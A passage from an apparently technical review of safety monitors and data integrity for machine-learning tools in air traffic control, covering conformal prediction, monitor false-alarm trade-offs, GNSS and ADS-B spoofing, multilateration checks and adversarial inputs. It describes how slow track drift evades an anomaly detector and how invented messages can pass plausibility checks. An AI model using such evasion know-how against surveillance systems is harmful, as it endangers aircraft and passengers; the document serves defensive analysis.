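Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The developer sets aside n landings that the model has not trained on and sorts the model's errors on them, |y − f(x)|, from smallest to largest. Then q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated share of misses. The range is C(x) = f(x) ± q, and it comes with a promise:

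P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 landings and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 9 knots, a prediction of 133 knots becomes a range of 124 to 142 knots. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the range is wider.

It does assume exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old landings and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time.

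Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors used to follow a bell curve centered on zero, and then aircraft start flying an average of 12 knots slower than predicted because they are nearly empty. Most of the new errors now rank near the top of the list instead of being equally likely to have any rank. The range of ±9 knots contains the true speed only 29% of the time, down from 90%. Because the range is still 18 knots wide, nothing on the screen shows the drop.

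Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If a rare aircraft type makes up 5% of landings, its predicted ranges could be right only half the time, and the overall rate would still be about 90% if the ranges for other types were right 92% of the time.

Cai and Koutsoukos apply the same kind of ranking to inputs. Each image gets a strangeness score a, such as the autoencoder's error, and the monitor computes

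p = (number of set-aside images with a score of at least a) / n.

If 3 of 1,000 set-aside images are at least as strange as the new one, p is 0.3%, and a monitor with a threshold of 1% raises an alarm. If the inputs were exchangeable, about 1% of familiar ones would cause false alarms. But successive images or radar updates resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. An aircraft with a slightly odd but harmless track will probably look odd again six seconds later, so one false alarm can become ten within a minute.

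### Three monitors on a landing camera

Dario and colleagues compared one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A tower camera would pose similar problems. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Keeping the runways separate makes this a fairer test than the random split in the Zurich study.

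The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach path. The second measured the same four image properties that Torens and colleagues used, and rejected an image if any was extreme compared with the training images. The third checked whether the values in the network's last internal layer were within the ranges they had when the network was right.

Three measures describe the results, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

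| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distance from training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model's behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the network's errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other. I don't find this very convincing, because the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, and the monitors removed 9.7. The network was therefore only slightly more accurate on the accepted images than on the full set. The monitor of the model's behaviour removed the most errors relative to the number of images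 it rejected, while the other two were barely better than chance on these images.

In the second experiment, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the same images. This did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so they left out the monitor of operating conditions. The table gives results for four of the fifteen cases, again as shares of all images.

| Added effect | Network wrong | Errors accepted by distance monitor | Correct results rejected by distance monitor | Errors accepted by behaviour monitor |
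|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

The distance monitor did very well on fog and noise, but mostly because it rejected nearly every image. In light noise it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was correct on about two thirds of them. It also accepted most of the network's errors in frosted blur, apparently because the blur changed the four properties too little. The behaviour monitor accepted most of the errors in all four cases.

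Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare. I'm less sure this carries over to a tower, because controllers would most want the software's help in fog. Dario and colleagues do say availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

In this test, the network was wrong on a fifth of the images. Unfamiliar inputs in air traffic services should be much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 inputs in a million are unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs.

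| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real. The share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, d is the share of those that the monitor detects and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising d to 100% would add only 5 real alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 10,500.

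A sector with 20 aircraft and a radar update every 6 seconds produces 200 inputs a minute. If 5% of these triggered false alarms, a controller would get ten a minute and would stop looking at them within the hour. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

### What it costs to reduce false alarms

A provider can raise the threshold so that an input must look more unfamiliar to trigger an alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow bell curves of the same width, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% also cuts detection from 95% to 58%. In the example, the monitor would then raise 58 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The controller would get far fewer false alarms, but the monitor would miss 42 unfamiliar inputs instead of 5. It would probably miss those that most closely resemble the training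 data, and Hodge and colleagues describe detecting such inputs as an open problem.

Another remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If successive false alarms were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms to 0.05³ of familiar inputs, or about 125 in a million. The monitor would still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of unfamiliar inputs, provided that each lasted for three updates. About 41% of alarms would then be real. In practice the gain is smaller because the same harmless oddity tends to trigger the monitor repeatedly. Waiting for the third radar update also delays the alarm by 12 seconds, during which an aircraft at 480 knots flies 1.6 nautical miles.

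Cai and Koutsoukos combine inputs more flexibly. In a simplified version, each input contributes a factor of 0.5/√p, and the monitor multiplies the factors from the last ten inputs. A very strange input with a p of 0.01 contributes 5, and an ordinary one with a p of 0.64 contributes 0.625. One strange input among nine ordinary ones gives a product of 0.07, which doesn't trigger an alarm. Ten strange inputs in a row give nearly ten million. The full method averages over many exponents instead of using only the square root.

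They tested the method in 200 simulated drives, 92 of which ran into heavier rain than the training data contained. They report very few false alarms and a delay of less than a second, although they seem to have tuned the alarm settings on the same drives. The method would suit a runway camera better than en-route radar. The simulated camera took ten images in half a second, but ten radar updates take about a minute, which is too long to wait if two aircraft are flying head-on.

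With graded warnings, the system can keep the sensitive threshold without treating every alarm as urgent. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the system leaves its domain completely, so that the pilot has time to prepare. They also describe a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds. Someone has to watch that count and decide when it is too high. People will also soon take little notice of a low-level warning that is on for much of the day.

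Even when individual alarms are useless, the number of alarms per day can be useful. At an airport with 600 landings a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, the system should raise about 30 alarms a day, and usually between 20 and 40. If it raises 60, something has probably changed, and engineers can investigate without interrupting a controller. The daily count comes too late to help with any particular landing.

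### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The figures in the base-rate example concern unfamiliar inputs, but a provider mostly wants to know when the system's answer is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) examines whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for detecting wrong answers. Dario and colleagues summarise its finding as a rough substitute at best, and in their own results the detectors flagged some correct answers and missed some wrong ones.

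In heavy fog, the network was right on 70.7% of the images, but the distance monitor rejected 94% of those. On the images without added effects, the same monitor accepted 80% of the network's errors. Many errors therefore happen on images that are ordinary by the four properties the monitor measured.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A monitor may raise an alarm in a building with black ceilings, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. In air traffic, a new airline's callsigns might similarly trigger a false alarm in a monitor for a trajectory predictor. Conversely, a predictor without weather data can be wrong about a completely normal track if the pilot is about to turn to avoid a storm.

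Testing only whether a monitor tells familiar from unfamiliar inputs can therefore make it look safer than it is. Hodge and colleagues found that some studies treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. They also point out that being correct 99% of the time does not make a system safe, because the remaining 1% can cause serious hazards. A provider would learn more by recording whether each rejected answer was wrong, as Dario and colleagues did. This is much easier for landing speeds than for conflicts that a controller has prevented.

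### Trials in live operation

Published tests of such a monitor in a live air traffic control system are hard to find, though a provider may have run unpublished ones. The drone flights by Torens and colleagues are among the closest substitutes because they used real sensors in real weather. But the weather was good, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and the researchers analysed the blur afterwards from recordings.

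Hodge and colleagues found that very few studies report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take. Running time could matter a lot for a monitor on a runway camera, though it probably matters little for one on a flow forecast.

A provider could fill much of this gap fairly cheaply by running a monitor on live traffic without showing its alarms to controllers. A few months of this would give a realistic false-alarm rate for that traffic. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses would take far longer, because someone would first have to find them among millions of ordinary ones.

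## How false positions and messages enter the air traffic picture

A runtime monitor checks for unusual inputs, so it can miss a false position that looks normal. A report of an airliner at 36,000 feet and 450 knots on a published route will pass most such checks, even if the airliner is ten miles from the reported position or doesn't exist.

False information can come from a real aircraft whose satellite receiver has picked up false signals, from a transmitter that imitates an aircraft, or from someone who imitates a pilot or controller by voice or text. Jamming and equipment faults can also degrade the traffic picture without anyone trying to deceive. Controllers need to know which of these has happened because a real aircraft shown in the wrong place still has to be kept clear of other traffic, while a nonexistent one does not.

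### Real aircraft in the wrong place

A GNSS receiver calculates its position and the time from the delays of signals from several satellites. Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein (2025) point out that these signals are weak when they arrive and that most lack the authentication that would let a receiver check who sent them. The European system Galileo recently added authentication to its open service. If false signals overpower the real ones, the receiver can compute a position that is wrong but fits all the signals it receives.

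Spoofing is seldom aimed at airliners. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the industry body for air navigation providers, attributes nearly all of it to states that are fighting or preparing for a conflict, whose signals also reach passing aircraft. ADS-B relies on satellite navigation alone for position, so a spoofed aircraft broadcasts a false position with its own callsign. The altitude usually stays correct because it comes from air pressure.

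According to CANSO, neither current avionics nor air traffic systems detect spoofing automatically. Some aircraft systems also fail to recover fully after the false signals stop, so a flight can carry a wrong position into a sector without interference.

Large position errors are easy to spot. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026) describes navigation systems that suddenly place an aircraft hundreds or thousands of kilometres from its route. A smaller error can be harder to see because the aircraft may steer by it. Suppose false signals shift an aircraft's computed position 3 miles to the north. If the autopilot relies on that position, it steers the aircraft south until the computed position is back on the route. The ADS-B reports then show the aircraft on its route when it is actually 3 miles south. If another flight is on a parallel route 7 miles to the south, the true gap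 is 4 miles, below the 5-mile separation minimum.

CANSO recommends software that compares each aircraft's position with its planned track and alerts the controller when they differ. This would catch a sudden jump, but not the error in this example, because the reported position matches the plan. Many airliners also navigate with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning without an outside signal and can limit or delay the error.

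In April 2024, an aircraft departing from an airport near a conflict zone turned right, towards high ground and arriving traffic, when it was supposed to turn left over water. CANSO lists this as a spoofing case. The approach controllers saw the conflict on their surveillance display and gave headings to resolve it.

### Aircraft that don't exist

ADS-B messages have no authentication. A transmitter on the ground could send messages in the standard format that describe an invented aircraft or give a false position for a real one. A ground receiver can decode such a message correctly but cannot tell from its contents who sent it.

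An invented aircraft could lead a controller to turn real traffic away from empty airspace. The turn would waste fuel and attention, and might bring the real aircraft closer to another one. False messages under a real aircraft's identity could be worse, because the controller might see two positions for one flight and have to decide which is real.

The evidence for this kind of attack comes mainly from experiments in which researchers generate the false messages themselves. Confirmed cases at working control centres are hard to find. The large numbers in news reports about spoofing refer to false satellite signals, so they don't show that false aircraft are appearing on controllers' screens.

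### False instructions by voice and text

Ordinary voice radio doesn't authenticate speakers. Pilots and controllers recognise each other by callsign, context and sometimes voice, and anyone who transmits on the frequency can imitate the callsign and context. The readback gives some protection. If a pilot reads back a descent that no controller ordered, the controller has a good chance of noticing unless the frequency is too busy.

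Software that checks readbacks may not help much against false instructions. The readback rule that Luvini and colleagues wrote raises no alert when a false instruction is followed by a correct readback.

Text messages travel by two main systems. Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) carries instructions and replies, and the older Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS) carries various messages between aircraft and the ground. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that weaknesses in authentication, encryption and protocol design leave these messages open to interception and spoofing. GAO gives the example of a false message that cancels a clearance, which could delay a flight or make it unsafe.

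A text message lacks clues that a voice can give, such as an odd accent or hesitation, and it looks the same on the cockpit display whoever sent it. GAO's finding shows that such an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out against an airliner.

False satellite signals can also disrupt genuine text messages. Each CPDLC message from an aircraft carries a time from the aircraft's clock, which is set by GNSS. According to CANSO, when spoofing makes this clock wrong, the ground system may detect the error and end the connection, and do so again each time the aircraft logs back on. The controller may then have to give every instruction by voice. CANSO also describes cases in which the crew sees a warning that a message from the ground took too long, but can still reply as normal.

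### Jamming and faults

A jammer drowns out satellite signals without needing to imitate them, and the receiver loses its position or reports a less accurate one. CANSO notes that avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, so pilots usually notice the failure. The ground system may lose the aircraft's ADS-B position or receive it with a lower quality value.

Jamming can still have serious consequences. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing all four people on board, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked air traffic control for headings. Investigators have not determined the cause, so it is unclear whether the jamming contributed.

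Some interference is accidental. In January 2022, GPS failed within 50 nautical miles of Denver's airport and at altitudes of up to 36,000 feet. London Economics' *GNSS disruption in major US airports* (2024) cites a finding by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that a source had unintentionally transmitted on a GPS frequency for 33 hours. Reflections from buildings and solar disturbances can also degrade the signals. A fault in an aircraft's receiver or transponder can produce a wrong report without any outside interference.

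### From a false report to a track

Each reported position comes with a quality value, which gives the ground system its first clue that the position may be bad. CANSO describes a scale for this value, the Position Integrity Category, which runs from 0 to 14. A value of 11 means the true position should be within 0.1 nautical miles of the reported one, and a value of 7 means within 0.6 nautical miles. CANSO treats any value below 7 as an interference incident.

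This works better for jamming than for spoofing. The receiver estimates its possible error from the signals it receives, and false signals can agree closely with each other. An aircraft that is 20 miles from its reported position could therefore broadcast a value of 11. Navigation engineers would call this hazardously misleading information. CANSO says the value alone does not show the full risk.

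Secondary radar measures an aircraft's position independently, so false satellite signals received by the aircraft don't affect the measurement, and the system can compare it with the position the aircraft reports. The system has to compare the two positions before merging them, because the usual way of merging gives more weight to the source with the smaller stated error.

Suppose the radar position xᵣ has a typical error σᵣ of 0.1 nautical miles, and the ADS-B position xₐ comes with a stated error σₐ of 0.02 miles. A common formula for the merged position is

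x = (xᵣ/σᵣ² + xₐ/σₐ²) / (1/σᵣ² + 1/σₐ²).

The radar has a weight of 100 and ADS-B has a weight of 2,500, so ADS-B contributes 96% of the merged track's position. If the radar position is right and the ADS-B position is wrong by 1 mile, the merged track is wrong by 0.96 miles.

Checking the difference between the two positions would prevent this. They should typically differ by √(0.1² + 0.02²), or about 0.1 miles, so a difference of 1 mile is roughly ten times too large. If the system rejected ADS-B whenever the difference exceeded 0.3 miles, most errors larger than that would not reach the track. An error of 0.3 miles is small compared with a separation minimum of 5 miles.

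The protection is weaker if the system compares each new report with its own track instead of with the radar. A slowly drifting false position moves the track a little each time, so the next false report matches it. Eventually the radar may look like the faulty sensor. A learned component that receives only the merged track would have no sign that the radar and the reports differ.

An invented aircraft should be easier to detect within radar coverage, because nothing replies to the radar. But real aircraft also disappear from radar behind hills or at low altitude, so a system that deleted every aircraft without a radar position would delete some real ones. Over oceans and remote areas, there may be no radar to compare with, and ADS-B may be the only frequent source of positions.

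### Checking a position by timing

Multilateration can check the position in an ADS-B message against the times at which receivers pick the message up. Suppose two ground receivers, A and B, hear the same message. The reported position is 5 km closer to A than to B, so the signal should reach A 16.7 microseconds earlier. If it arrives 66.7 microseconds earlier instead, the transmitter is 20 km closer to A.

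| | Difference in distance | Difference in arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the reported position | 5 km | 16.7 microseconds |
| Measured by the receivers | 20 km | 66.7 microseconds |
| Mismatch | 15 km | 50 microseconds |

If the receivers' clocks agree to within 0.1 microseconds, timing error accounts for only about 30 metres of this mismatch. Either the reported position must be wrong or the receivers must have a serious fault.

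The check works for both deceived and invented aircraft. With enough receivers, multilateration finds where the signal came from. For a deceived aircraft, this is its true position, which controllers can use to keep other traffic away. For an invented aircraft, it is the location of the false transmitter, which is useful to investigators but should not appear on the traffic display.

A false position passes a test with two receivers if it lies on the same curve as the transmitter. A third receiver gives two more curves and usually exposes the error. A system that doesn't take the altitude from the message normally needs a fourth receiver to determine the aircraft's height.

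The check also depends on the receivers' layout. Suppose A and B are 40 km apart and an aircraft is flying away from both, along the line through them. On a flat map, it is 40 km closer to the nearer receiver than to the other, whether it is 50 km or 150 km away. A report that is wrong by 100 km in that direction would therefore pass this pair's check. Receivers spread around the aircraft would catch the error, but mountains, water and cost limit where a provider can put them. At low altitude, hills and buildings can leave only one receiver with a clear signal.

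Satellites can do a similar check where ground receivers can't reach. CANSO describes a service from Aireon, a company that collects ADS-B messages from orbit. The service compares the times at which several satellites receive the same message and estimates how far the aircraft is from its reported position. The satellites' timing is accurate to a few hundred nanoseconds, and 300 nanoseconds corresponds to about 90 metres. Aireon contributed to the CANSO guidance, which gives no error rates for the service, so an independent test would be useful.

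### Clocks that depend on the same satellites

CANSO notes that most multilateration systems keep their receivers' clocks in step with GNSS time. Interference near the ground stations could therefore make an aircraft report a wrong position and also impair the multilateration used to check it, which would be a common-cause failure.

If all the clocks shift by the same amount, the differences between arrival times don't change. But an error of 50 microseconds in one clock could hide the mismatch in the earlier example, or make a correct position look 15 km wrong. A clock fault should cause errors for many aircraft at once, since that receiver records the wrong arrival time for every signal. With few aircraft in range, engineers would have less evidence of the fault.

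GNSS interference can also affect radar. In August 2024, all the aircraft symbols in one sector near a conflict zone moved back to earlier positions for about five seconds, and two symbols disappeared. An aircraft at 480 knots covers about 0.7 nautical miles in that time. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the centre's five radars, which used GNSS clocks to time their data. They stopped using the radars' GNSS antennas and synchronised the internal clocks with another time source on the ground. According to CANSO, this has worked well so far.

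Primary radar measures an aircraft's position from its echo, without satellites or a transponder. But if the radar data carry a GNSS timestamp, the tracking software can still put the aircraft in the wrong place. CANSO also states that a provider has no risk from GNSS interference if all its surveillance data come from primary radar, which seems too strong after the August case.

### What the interference counts measure

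Detection tools can find spoofed aircraft from the positions the aircraft broadcast. False signals in one area often give many receivers the same wrong position, so one method looks for different aircraft that report roughly the same place at the same time. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) traces this method to GPSwise, a tool SkAI Data Services developed with the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. The method doesn't depend on pilot reports, but it can miss an isolated aircraft or one whose false position differs from the others.

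SkAI's figures are among the most widely quoted. According to La Nación's *Tu avión se desvía 1000 millas* (2026), spoofing cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. In the Gulf, the number of spoofed flights rose from 14 in January 2026 to 99 in February and 5,381 in March, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. La Nación writes that the flights reported spoofing. If the figures come from GPSwise, that probably means the aircraft's broadcasts showed it, whether or not the pilots noticed. The article refers to flights in the Gulf but cases in the Baltic, so the two sets of figures may not count the same thing.

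Official counts often combine jamming and spoofing. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) cites a joint report by Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, seen by Swedish television, that put the number of affected flights over northern Europe at 122,600 in the first four months of 2025. In April, 27.4% of the region's flights were affected. The six countries blame Russia. *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* notes that Moscow has denied similar charges from Estonia and Finland.

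Other counts depend on people filing reports. FTN News' *German Flights Disrupted by GPS Spoofing Surge in 2025* (2025) cites 447 disruptions recorded by Germany's air navigation provider between January and August 2025, compared with 25 two years earlier. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment, said that EASA had 6,000 reports of spoofing for 2024 and that the real number was believed to be 50 times higher. That would be 300,000, but it is a supplier's rough estimate.

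| Source of the count | Place and period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkAI, in La Nación | Baltic region, 2025 | 59,447 | Cases of spoofing |
| SkAI, in La Nación | Gulf, March 2026 | 5,381 | Flights with spoofing |
| Six governments, in Volokita | Northern Europe, January to April 2025 | 122,600 | Flights affected by jamming or spoofing |
| German provider, in FTN News | Baltic Sea and nearby, mainly; January to August 2025 | 447 | Recorded disruptions |
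| One flight information region, in CANSO | Near a conflict zone, 2024 | 2,653 | Controllers' reports of jamming or spoofing |

None of these totals measures how often a false position reached a controller's screen. The last row comes closest because CANSO breaks the reports down by effect. Controllers classified 799 of the 2,653 events as spoofing. They had to give headings to 513 aircraft that could no longer navigate on their own, and 50 aircraft deviated from their clearances. One report concerned the radars. CANSO says there are no clear rules on what crews must report, so the region's true numbers are probably higher.

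Nine of the 50 deviations were unexpected climbs, often after false terrain warnings in the cockpit. One of these climbs, caused by a wrong position, led to a loss of separation that endangered another aircraft, even though a controller could see the climb.

### What GAO found at the FAA

GAO's audit, published on 21 September 2026, examined how well the FAA is prepared for interference with radio signals. GAO chose eight systems that depend on radio and compared their security documents with federal standards. According to AVweb, the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of them. GAO did not try to attack the systems, so the audit shows gaps in preparation but not how easily an attack would succeed.

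The FAA also has no defined way to detect every kind of radio threat as it happens. GAO says suitable monitoring tools exist, but the FAA doesn't have them and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. In GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, FAA officials cited budget constraints as a main reason. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), a blog post on the full report, adds that the FAA's system for improving GPS accuracy can flag poor performance but can't detect spoofing or find its source.

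This is a serious gap for silent failures. A crew will probably tell a controller if it loses GPS, but it may see nothing to report if its navigation display shows a plausible false position.

GAO's nine recommendations include continuous monitoring for interference, jamming and spoofing, stronger authentication and data protection for ACARS and CPDLC, a fuller assessment of the risks, and better coordination with other agencies and the industry. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine on the FAA's behalf. Authentication will probably take the longest. A signature on a message is useful only if the equipment at both ends can create and check it, so aircraft and ground systems in many countries would have to change together.

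### The Dallas disruption of 2022

GAO's blog post attributes the GPS disruption near Dallas in October 2022 to a spoofing attack. It says the event confused controllers, delayed more than 230 departures and forced pilots to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance. Bureaucracy Times, describing the full report, refers more cautiously to interference with signs of spoofing.

Other accounts support the caution. According to The Space Review, the FAA warned pilots at 4:51 pm on 17 October. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, reports in *FAA Warns Airline Pilots as GPS Signals Disrupted Around Dallas* that government representatives later said the event lasted 44 hours and ended by itself, and that nobody had identified the source. Stanford researchers concluded that the interference lasted 24 hours and that the air traffic system took another 20 to recover.

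Accounts of the damage also differ. RNT Foundation's *GPS interference caused the FAA to reroute Texas air traffic. Experts stumped* (2022) reports that American and Southwest Airlines said their operations were unaffected, though the foundation doubted this because some departures were late. GAO may have information that isn't public, but without a known source, the public evidence doesn't establish that anyone meant to attack air traffic, even if the signals had some features of spoofing. GAO also says in its blog post that Denver was attacked in 2022, although CISA attributed that event to an unintentional transmission.

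Quick warnings can help investigators stop spoofing. In a later case in Texas, aviation users alerted the FAA at once, and officials found the source and had it stopped, according to Inside GNSS. Some people speculated that the source was a system for disabling drones. The RNT Foundation's *Spoofing at Dallas* (2026) reports that GPSwise detected another event near Dallas in March 2026, which lasted two minutes and affected 12 aircraft. An investigator who had to wait for a pilot's report would probably have started after the signals had stopped.

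## What false data does to learned predictions and attack detectors

A false position causes harm only when a person or a program acts on it, and software often acts first, because a trajectory predictor uses the position before a controller has looked closely at the track. *Phased Flight Trajectory Prediction with Deep Learning* (2022) describes trajectory prediction as the core component of the systems that forecast sector capacity and traffic load in the United States and Europe, so one false track can affect several tools at once.

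### Three false inputs in three tools

The table shows how three kinds of false input would affect a conflict detector, a flow forecast and an arrival sequencer (software that orders and spaces arriving aircraft). The entries are inferred from how such tools work, not measured.

| False input | Conflict detector | Arrival sequencer | Flow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real aircraft in the wrong place | Missed conflict, or a false alert if the false position is near other traffic | Poor plan: wrong gap or wrong order | Little change unless the error is very large |
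| Aircraft that doesn't exist | False alert | Poor plan: a gap nobody uses | Little change if the forecast relies on flight plans |
| Real aircraft missing | Missed conflict | Poor plan: two aircraft for one gap | Little change if the forecast relies on flight plans |

An aircraft shown in the wrong place is the hardest of these to notice. In the earlier example of two parallel flights, even a perfect conflict detector would use the false reports to predict a gap of 7 miles when the real gap is 4 miles. Neither the controller nor the pilots would see anything wrong, so only a comparison with radar or multilateration is likely to expose the error.

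A smaller error can be dangerous on final approach. If the controller aims for a final gap of 3 miles and the follower's reported position is a mile too far back, the aircraft end up only about 2 miles apart. The crew behind might see the aircraft ahead in clear weather, but not in cloud. In a flow forecast, a 3-mile error shifts a flight's timing by only about 22 seconds at 480 knots. A jump of a thousand miles could put the flight in another sector's count, but a flow manager would probably notice only if this happened to many flights.

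Conflict detectors compare aircraft in pairs. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and one invented aircraft adds 20 more, any of which can cause a false alert. The controller can check whether an aircraft is real by calling it and looking for it on radar. A sequencer that accepted the invented aircraft would reserve a gap for it, and a 3-mile gap at 140 knots takes up 77 seconds of runway time.

If one of the 20 real aircraft disappears from the data instead, the detector can't raise an alert for any of the 19 pairs that include it. People are more likely than the software to notice this, because the controller has usually talked to the crew and still has the flight plan, unless the aircraft disappears before its first call. If the sequencer gives the missing aircraft's gap to another flight, the approach controller will probably find out when both crews call.

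### Strange errors and plausible ones

If a receiver suddenly reports a position hundreds of miles away, the input is unlike the training data, so a runtime monitor has a good chance of detecting it. An attacker, however, will try to produce data that look normal.

In *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing*, Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues (2020) tested a published detector, an autoencoder that learned from ordinary flights and checks 15 messages at a time. They altered recordings of European flights in the five ways the detector's designers had used to test it. The detector caught random noise, a section of a different route, a drifting altitude and a drifting speed, but not missing messages.

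The team then tried its own alteration, which slowly shifted the track of a flight from Oslo to Paris by 100 kilometres. That is more than ten times the en-route separation minimum, yet the detector's score stayed far below the alarm threshold. The change was spread over thousands of messages, so any 15 of them probably looked like part of an ordinary flight. Cretin and colleagues noticed that the score had become unusually smooth, which was visible on a graph. A controller would not be watching that graph, but comparing the track with the filed route would probably reveal an error this large.

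Signs of false data can also appear in a model's behaviour. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a simulated drone whose learned policy estimates how well the rest of the flight will go. These estimates fell after spoofing began and stayed low, and the drone made an emergency landing. A monitor could check for such a fall, but by then the drone would already have been steering by false positions.

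### The most harmful small change

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, bounded change that makes the model's error as large as possible. If x is the input, y the right answer and L the error, the change δ is the one that gives

max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ κᵢ for every measurement i,

where κᵢ is the largest change allowed in that measurement. Random noise of the same size usually does much less harm because its effects partly cancel out. The conflict-resolution models that Guleria found robust to random noise could therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

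Much of the evidence on trajectory prediction comes from self-driving cars, which predict the paths of nearby vehicles. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports that minor changes to a vehicle's track raised the prediction error by about 150%. Smoothing the tracks and adding varied examples to the training data reduced the error under attack by 28%. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a model of vehicle motion to keep the altered tracks realistic, and still raised the error by more than 50%. The studies aren't directly comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show how much the physical limits weakened the attack. If an aircraft predictor with a typical error of 1 mile were equally vulnerable, its error would grow to between 1.5 and 2.5 miles.

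Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, estimate the worst case for small drones that keep apart by changing speed. For small errors, the most that false measurements can lower the policy's estimate of its future performance is roughly

Σ κᵢ |∂V/∂sᵢ|,

where V is that estimate and sᵢ is one measurement, such as another drone's position. Each measurement contributes its largest possible error multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it.

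The same reasoning shows how much an independent sensor can help a conflict detector. Suppose the predicted gap between two aircraft changes by 0.5 miles for each mile of position error and by 0.05 miles for each knot of speed error. Errors of up to 3 miles and 10 knots could shift the prediction by up to 2 miles. If checking positions against radar rules out position errors above 0.3 miles, the largest shift falls to 0.65 miles.

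The physics of flight also limits what false data can show. Jansen, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Trust the Crowd*, reject a report if the aircraft appears to have moved more than 500 metres in a second, about twice an airliner's cruising speed. They also predict each position from the previous report's position, speed and direction, and allow an error of 100 metres. But they assume that an attacker who invents the whole message can make these values agree. Such an attacker could pass both checks while moving a false track any distance, as long as it never moves too fast.

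Training can make a model more robust. Zongo and colleagues trained their drones against worst-case errors and report almost no collisions in simulation at corruption levels of up to 35%, fewer than with ordinary training. However, they based the position errors on the 10 to 60 metres they cite for GPS receivers among tall buildings. Even 60 metres (about 0.03 nautical miles) is far less than the position errors of spoofed airliners.

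The model also gives every observation the same chance of being false. Even if that chance is 35%, ten observations in a row would all be false only about once in 36,000 attempts, provided each is independent of the others. A spoofed airliner can report false positions for many minutes, so the result doesn't show that a learned separation tool could cope with such an aircraft.

### Detectors tested on simulated attacks

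Another approach is to detect false ADS-B data before other software uses them. Jansen and colleagues built a system that checks which receivers heard a message as well as what the message contains. They used 132.9 million messages collected over Europe on 15 February 2020 by 729 volunteer receivers in the OpenSky Network, a public archive of aircraft broadcasts. They divided the area into squares about 10 kilometres wide and trained decision trees on which receivers usually hear an aircraft in each square. A position report is suspicious if the receivers that heard it don't match those that usually hear aircraft in the reported square.

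The researchers simulated satellite spoofing by turning the reported path in 1,000 recorded tracks away from the real one by a fixed angle. The table shows the results when the system averaged its scores over five minutes. The last column is an estimate for an aircraft at 480 knots.

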